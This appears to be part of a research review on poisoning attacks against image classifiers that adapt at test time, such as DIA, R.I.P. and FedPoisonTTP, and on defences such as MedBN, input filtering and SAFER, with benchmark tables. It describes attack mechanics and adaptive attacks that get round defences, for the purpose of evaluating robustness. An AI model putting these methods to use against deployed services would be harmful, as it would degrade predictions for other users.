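The tests used batches of 200 images, a fifth of them malicious, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the benign error for TENT.

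| Dataset | No attack | TePA's loss | DIA, predicted labels | DIA, true labels | FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.72% | 20.81% | 20.67% | 33.62% | 37.95% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 49.39% | 52.68% | 52.67% | 62.64% | 62.21% |
| ImageNet-C | 42.33% | – | 45.11% | 50.65% | 50.63% |

FCA matches DIA without the labels and does better on CIFAR-10-C, but the labels are the only one of DIA's advantages it gives up. The attacker still computes the loss on the other images in the batch and, in the main tests, uses the current weights. When Rifat and colleagues restricted the attacker to the initial weights, the error on CIFAR-10-C fell only to 35.98%. They don't report a test in which the attacker cannot see the other images, as Su and colleagues require.

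Shared batch statistics probably account for most of FCA's effect, as they do for DIA's. TeBN makes no gradient update, yet its error on CIFAR-10-C under FCA was 38.87%, slightly higher than TENT's. The role of batch statistics may also explain why TePA's loss, which is designed to cause lasting changes to the model, had so little effect here.

### Sending the model its own mistakes

*R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024), short for "reusing of incorrect predictions", proposes an attack that uses no surrogate and alters no pixels. The attacker chooses a class, submits labelled images of it, and notes which ones the target misclassifies. The attacker then resubmits those images and keeps adding newly misclassified ones to the collection. This requires seeing only the predicted class, without knowing the weights, the architecture or the adaptation method.

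A model that treats its own predictions as labels slightly reinforces a mistake each time it sees the misclassified image. Many methods also train on randomly altered copies of each image, which spreads the wrong label to similar images. If the attacker keeps submitting images of dogs that the model classifies as cats, the boundary between the two classes shifts and the model mistakes more dogs for cats, giving the attacker more images to submit.

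Hoang and colleagues first simulated this with two classes on a line, centred at −1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. After 120 steps, the classifier assigned almost everything to one class, but only if it both received its own mistakes and learned from altered copies. With the mistakes alone, the boundary moved but the classifier did not collapse.

They then attacked seven adaptation methods, sending 500 batches of 64 images with impulse noise. The table gives the error for four of the methods, averaged over the classes, the course of the attack and ten choices of victim class.

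| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 72.9% | 72.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% | 55.0% | 36.1% | 56.9% |

Every method did worse under attack than the frozen model on CIFAR-100-C, but none did on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C the attack had little effect on most methods, and EATA's error rose only from 75.68% to 75.71%.

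CoTTA held up well here too, but ROID, which Su and colleagues' attacks barely affected, lost 9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 18 on CIFAR-100-C. The two tests differ in how much of the stream the attacker controls. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker occupies the stream for a long time, and it is unclear how well the attack would work if other people's images arrived between the attacker's and corrected some of the mistakes.

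Their results contradict their claim that the attack succeeds only against methods that learn from altered copies. EATA does not use such copies, yet it lost 5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 13 on CIFAR-100-C. In their separate tests on a simple baseline, methods with altered copies suffered more, and stronger alterations increased the damage, so the copies seem to amplify the attack without being necessary for it.

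The paper presents R.I.P. as the first black-box attack on such models, a claim that holds only if TePA counts as white-box. Rifat and colleagues call TePA black-box, which is closer to Cong and colleagues' own description. An attacker using R.I.P. needs less knowledge than one using TePA, because they don't have to know the adaptation method, but they do need answers from the target model.

### Poison that travels between devices

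Federated learning combines the changes that separate devices make to their copies of a model, so an attacker who poisons one phone's copy may also damage the others. A central server sends a shared model to many devices, called clients. Each client updates the model on its own images and returns the changes to the weights, which the server averages into the next shared model. The images stay on the device, but a poisoned image can still affect other clients through these weight changes.

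*FedPoisonTTP* adapts Su and colleagues' method to a setting where the attacker controls one client and cannot see other clients' images or updates. To estimate the next shared model, the attacker averages the server's recent changes, subtracts their own estimated past contribution, and adds the update that their poisoned images would cause. When the real shared model arrives, they compare its predictions with those of the estimated model and correct the estimate for the next round. The attack uses the NHE and BLE losses and a simpler feature constraint that matches only means and variances.

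The paper's grey-box attacker is not supposed to see the live weights, but the server sends them the shared model in every round they take part in. Their information is therefore much more recent than what Su and colleagues' attacker gets from a cloud service. This probably explains why an attacker with full access did hardly any better than the grey-box attacker.

The threat model has one malicious client, but the main experiments have five out of ten. Each malicious client poisons half of its images, so a quarter of all images are poisoned. The table shows the honest clients' accuracy with ordinary averaging (FedAvg) and without averaging.

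| Dataset and method | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attack | No averaging, no attack | No averaging, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, TENT | 81.19% | 77.95% | 81.08% | 80.97% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 81.61% | 74.82% | 81.78% | 78.45% |
| CIFAR-100-C, TENT | 68.13% | 55.15% | 68.59% | 67.18% |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 65.94% | 50.67% | 66.24% | 61.73% |

Honest clients running CoTTA lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.5 on CIFAR-100-C even without averaging, when malicious clients should have no way to affect them. The runs with and without the attack must therefore differ in some other way, perhaps in which images the honest clients received. This makes the smaller losses with averaging hard to interpret, and about half of CoTTA's 6.8-point loss on CIFAR-10-C may have nothing to do with poisoning. TENT's 13-point loss on CIFAR-100-C is much easier to attribute to poisoning,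 since TENT lost 1.4 points there without averaging.

CoTTA lost more accuracy than TENT here, the reverse of what Su and colleagues found. *FedPoisonTTP* attributes this to CoTTA updating more weights and sending them to the server. The new losses also had less of an advantage over TePA's entropy loss, which left the honest clients at 56.86% accuracy with TENT on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 55.15% for NHE with the feature constraint and 67.29% for BLE with it. On CIFAR-10-C, NHE did slightly more damage without the constraint, which contradicts the paper's statement that the combination was always the strongest.

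### What is documented about real services

The reviewers of Cong and colleagues' paper had asked whether several users would really update one shared model. The four later papers describe such systems, but none names a service that adapts one image classifier to many users' unlabelled images.

Su and colleagues have their attacker target a cloud service, and they mention ResNet, DINOv2 and the Segment Anything Model as models with publicly available initial weights. They do not say that anyone runs these models as a shared service that adapts to its inputs. Rifat and colleagues assume an unnamed victim with a malicious insider. *FedPoisonTTP* mentions phones, browsers and networked sensors as possible clients, but its experiments simulate ten clients with benchmark images.

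Hoang and colleagues cite OpenAI's developer guide to argue that commercial services usually reveal neither their source model nor its training data. This supports their decision to give the attacker no weights, but it is not evidence that the service adapts to its users' inputs. Their argument also conflicts with Su and colleagues' view that an attacker could realistically know the initial weights. Both could be right, since one operator may deploy a public model and another may train its own.

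Shared adapting classifiers may still exist, since companies have little reason to publish how they update their models. But the percentages in these studies describe simulated services whose designers chose the settings that matter most, including how often the operator resets the model and what the service returns. Rifat and colleagues argue that frequent resets would remove the threat from attacks such as TePA, which need time to accumulate damage. Su and colleagues' surrogate learns from full probabilities, so an attacker couldn't train it as they describe if the service returned only the name of the predicted class. That output would still give an R.I.P. attacker everything they need.

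## Defences and how far they held, 2023 to 2026

An operator who wants a model to keep adapting can try to remove the attacker's changes from incoming images, train the model to be less sensitive to them, or limit how far any image can alter the model. Cong and colleagues tested the first two approaches in 2023 on one target, the two-branch ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted with TTT. They sent it 100 poisoned images and measured its accuracy on foggy images.

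### Filtering the images

The operator cannot tell which images are poisoned, so a filter has to process every image. Cong and colleagues tried three filters, and the poisoned images still lowered the model's accuracy with each one.

One filter rounds colour values to fewer levels to try to erase small changes. With 4 bits per value, there are 16 levels, 17 steps apart on the 255-step scale. The attacker's changes of up to 32 steps span nearly two levels, so many of them survive. With 2 bits, there are only 4 levels, 85 steps apart. If the pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 32 then disappears at about 62% of pixels but grows to 85 at the other 38%, so the average change is still 32.

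Another filter enlarges each image to a random size between 32 and 40 pixels and pads it with zeros. This was unlikely to help because PoiGen randomly resizes and pads images while altering them, so its changes already had to work under such transformations.

The last filter was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The poison worked at quality settings of 90, 50 and 10 out of 100, and accuracy was lower at lower settings.

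### Why adversarial training both worked and did not

For the fourth defence, Cong and colleagues trained the target model on ordinary images and on images that PoiGen had altered to raise the rotation loss. The model learned to predict the class and rotation of both kinds of image. Each altered training image took 40 gradient steps to make, compared with 240 for the attack itself.

They write in the introduction that none of the four defences is effective, but acknowledge in the conclusion that poisoned images no longer reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy in their test. The two statements are consistent if "effective" in the introduction means good enough to deploy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adversarial training lowers accuracy in fog from 74% to 65%, and that 100 poisoned images leave it at 65%. The defence has stopped the poisoning completely, but users lose nine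 points of accuracy in fog whether or not anyone attacks. An operator would accept that loss if they expected an attack to cut the undefended model's accuracy to 40%, but not if they expected no attack.

Cong and colleagues plot the loss of accuracy but don't give a number for it. They report that the defence makes each epoch (one pass through the training images) take about 13 times as long, which they consider unrealistic for larger models. The defence also has to be in place before deployment, so it can't help an operator who has only a finished model.

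### Replacing the mean with the median

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced median batch normalisation, a defence against attacks through shared batch statistics that can work without retraining. It normalises each channel using the median of its activations over the batch instead of the mean.

Suppose that five activations in a channel are 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6. Their mean and median are both 2.0. An attacker now replaces the 2.6 with 12:

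| | Before the attack | After, with the mean | After, with MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2.0 | 3.88 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 | 4.07 | 4.48 |
| Normalised value of the 2.2 | 0.50 | −0.41 | 0.04 |

With the mean, an activation that was above the centre ends up below it, and its sign flips. With the median, the sign stays correct, but the signal almost vanishes because MedBN still computes the variance as the mean squared distance from the median, which a single extreme value can inflate without limit. Park and colleagues also tried the median distance, which in this example would be 0.2 both before and after the attack. It gave a strong defence but lowered ordinary accuracy too much, so they kept the mean for the variance.

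Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, while the median stays between the smallest and largest honest values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. In a batch of 200 images, up to 99 can be malicious before this guarantee fails. The attacker can still move the median within the range of the honest values. If the attacker replaced the two lowest of the five values with 12, the median would rise to 2.6, and replacing three would let the attacker set the median to any value.

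MedBN was tested against the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). The attacker knew the model, the adaptation method, the defence, and every image and label in the batch, and could change the malicious images in any way that kept pixel values valid. The table gives the results for TENT when one batch was attacked after a series of ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Targeted success, mean | Targeted success, MedBN | Benign error, mean | Benign error, MedBN |
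|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 72.4% | 18.4% | 28.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 79.3% | 4.2% | 55.1% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 91.5% | 0.4% | 72.8% | 68.0% |

MedBN, which normalises with the batch median instead of the mean, protects a targeted image much better than it protects the whole batch. For TeBN, which uses batch statistics but makes no gradient update, an indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10-C raised the error on benign images by 16 points with the mean and by 7 with the median. Without an attack, MedBN raised TeBN's error by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, 0.7 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C.

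Despite the proof, a minority of malicious images can still do harm. When 40% of a CIFAR-10-C batch was malicious, the targeted attack on TeBN succeeded in 38.3% of trials with MedBN and 99.5% with the mean. The inflated standard deviation may explain some of the attacks that still succeeded with MedBN.

Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only TENT's initial weights. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C fell to 53.7% when batch normalisation used the mean and to 11.2% with MedBN. The surrogate was an exact copy of the target before adaptation, so the result is weak evidence about transfer from a separately trained model.

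MedBN works only where images share statistics, so it does not apply to a TTT model with group normalisation. It would probably not help DUA either. All 64 images in a DUA batch are copies of one upload, so if that upload is poisoned, the whole batch is. In TENT, MedBN's median protects the normalisation, but the poisoned images still contribute to the gradient that changes the scale and shift.

### Blending old statistics with new ones

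An operator can also give each new batch less weight. If a layer keeps 80% of its previous mean and takes 20% from the current batch, the attack in the five-value example moves the mean from 2.0 to 2.38 instead of 3.88. Park and colleagues found that the targeted attack succeeded in 18.2% of trials on CIFAR-10-C with this setting, compared with 83.9% for TeBN. Adding MedBN reduced the success rate to 8.7%.

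This defence slows adaptation. When the weather turns foggy, five batches replace only 67% of the old statistics, whereas TeBN replaces them all immediately. Wu and colleagues had proposed a related defence that mixes the training statistics into those of each batch, except in the last layers. Their defence reduced the success rate to 33.9%.

### Limiting what the model learns

A poisoned image can affect other people's predictions in two ways, through statistics and through lasting changes to the model. To limit the lasting changes, Su and colleagues looked at what the more resistant adaptation methods had in common. They separately added confidence thresholds, augmentation, weight averaging and random restoration of parameters to plain entropy minimisation, which was very sensitive to poisoning on its own. They concluded that all four practices could make adaptation more robust.

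A confidence threshold makes the model skip images with uncertain predictions. If a ten-class model skips images with an entropy above 0.9, it ignores a notch high-entropy (NHE) image that reaches its goal, which has an entropy of 2.2. But it learns from a balanced low-entropy (BLE) image that gives a wrong class a probability of 0.9, because that image has an entropy of only 0.54. The threshold also slows adaptation, since fewer images contribute to each update. It probably has little effect on ordinary accuracy, because Niu and colleagues found that uncertain images help least and can do harm.

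Thresholds do not stop DIA either. Park and colleagues found that its malicious images tended to have low entropy, although the attack does not aim for this. They applied two published filters, one based on entropy and one on confidence, to batches that were 20% malicious. At least 15% of the images that passed were malicious. The malicious images also had small gradients, so SAR's search for parameters at which the loss is stable, which is meant to guard against large gradients, offered little protection.

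Augmentation averages the model's predictions over several altered copies of an image. A change that depends on exact pixel positions may fool the model on one copy but not on the others, in which case averaging moves the label back towards the right class. This should weaken NHE and BLE, as long as their changes do not survive the alterations. Each copy requires another pass through the network. In Hoang and colleagues' tests on a simple baseline, however, learning from altered copies made the R.I.P. attack more damaging.

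CoTTA uses weight averaging, in which the labels come from a slowly moving average of the model's weights. If this average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, it reflects only 9.6% of a sudden shift in the adapting model after ten steps, but 99% after 500. Averaging therefore delays NHE, BLE and useful adaptation equally, and it helps most against short attacks.

One result from Su and colleagues fits this limitation. On ImageNet-C, ordinary adversarial examples raised CoTTA's error by 5.8 points when spread through the stream and by 9.9 points when concentrated in a shorter period. But this is a single comparison, and concentrating the attack did not have the same effect on every method.

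CoTTA also uses random restoration, which resets a random share of the weights to their original values at each step. If that share is 1%, about 63% of the weights have been reset at least once after 100 steps. A weight that an attacker keeps pushing in one direction moves, on average, no further than about 100 steps' worth from its starting point. The damage also fades once the attack stops, even if no ordinary image pushes the weight back. Like averaging, restoration does not depend on the attack loss, and it erases good and bad changes at the same rate.

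These drawbacks did not make the protected methods worse than TENT overall. When Su and colleagues tested them without an attack, EATA, SAR, CoTTA and ROID all had lower errors than TENT on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, SAR and ROID had lower errors, and CoTTA's error was about the same. Long streams damage plain entropy minimisation even without an attack, and the same safeguards reduce this damage. However, each method combines several practices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any single one.

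### Comparing several views of each image

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, developed the idea of augmentation into a defence called SAFER, which wraps around an existing adaptation method. It works in four steps:

1. Make four altered copies of each image. Every copy gets some blurring or other smoothing, and may also get noise, colour changes or small geometric changes.
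2. Run the original and the copies through the network, and measure how strongly the features of each view correlate with those of the others.
3. Discard the view that agrees least.
4. Average the remaining predictions, weighted by agreement, and give the result to TENT or another method as its prediction.

If the original has an average agreement of 0.2 and the four copies have 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.24, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.20. The reasoning is that smoothing weakens the attacker's change in every copy, so the unsmoothed original should stand out. But the formula as written averages agreement over the whole batch, so all the images share the same weights. In a mixed batch, SAFER would then drop the original view of attacked and ordinary images alike.

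Koziak and Guo tested transfer directly, with an attacker who cannot see the target's weights and trains a surrogate on labelled images similar to those the target will receive. The attacker then alters images in 20 gradient steps, with a budget of 8/255, to make the surrogate misclassify them. The altered images replace a fixed share of each batch of 64. The main dataset, PACS, contains the same classes of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Koziak and Guo trained a ResNet-18 on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four test styles.

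| Method | No attack | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 80.1% | – | 37.6% |
| Frozen, adversarially trained | 58.1% | – | 57.8% |
| TENT | 85.3% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| TENT with MedBN | 83.8% | – | 25.0% |
| TENT with blurring | 85.1% | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| TENT with JPEG | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| TENT with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

The adversarially trained network lost almost no accuracy under attack, but its accuracy started 22 points lower. This illustrates the tradeoff from 2023, though for a frozen model.

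These accuracies include the attacked images, so they do not measure error on benign images. When every image is attacked, no benign images remain. The attacked images are also ordinary adversarial examples, and nothing in the attack loss is designed to make the model adapt wrongly.

The column for half-attacked streams allows a rough estimate of the harm to other users. If TENT classified the attacked images as badly there as in the fully attacked stream, it must have classified about 78% of the ordinary images correctly, 7 points less than without an attack. By the same estimate, ordinary images lost about 3 points with SAFER and almost nothing with JPEG compression. Roughly nine tenths of TENT's overall drop would then come from evasion and the rest from poisoning. The experiment does not test the assumption behind this estimate, but the estimate suggests that the large gains in the table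 are mostly against evasion.

MedBN's poor result does not contradict the protection that Park and colleagues measured against DIA. At an attack rate of 100%, the share of malicious inputs is far above the half that a median can tolerate, and the attack was not designed to distort batch statistics.

JPEG compression came within a point of SAFER when half the images were attacked, and within four when all were. JPEG compression had failed in the 2023 test, but that test used a budget four times as large, images 32 pixels wide instead of 224, and an attack that poisoned TTT. JPEG also needs only one pass through the network per image, compared with five for SAFER. Koziak and Guo found that two altered copies of each image gave most of the benefit, at about three times the computation of plain TENT.

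Koziak and Guo report that, without an attack, SAFER lowered accuracy by one or two points in most cases on PACS and on VLCS, a set of four photograph collections, but TENT lost about five points on two of the VLCS collections. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four styles, SAFER lowered TENT's accuracy on artistic images from 56.4% to 51.2% without an attack and raised it from 2.6% to 40.3% under a full attack. A variant that gives the original view more weight when the views agree raised TENT's accuracy on PACS to 85.8% without an attack, but TENT reached only 63.8% with this variant under a full attack.

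### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once an attacker plans for it. Park and colleagues tested this by adding a term to DIA that keeps the median of the malicious images close to that of the ordinary ones. The new attack succeeded in only 7.5% of trials against TENT with MedBN, compared with 18.4% without the term. The lower rate is weak evidence of robustness, because the added term made the attack worse. The 18.4% is more informative, since that attacker already computed gradients through MedBN's statistics. In May 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen reported that a trigger-based attack remained effective against existing defences.

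SAFER did not withstand an attacker who knew about it. On the paintings in PACS, its protection hardly changed when Koziak and Guo used a stronger standard attack with the same budget, and it declined gradually as they raised the budget to 16/255. But it collapsed when the attacker optimised the images through the same kinds of random alteration that SAFER applies. Input diversification follows a similar principle, but the attack in the main experiments used no random resizing, so those results do not show how SAFER would perform against images made with PoiGen.
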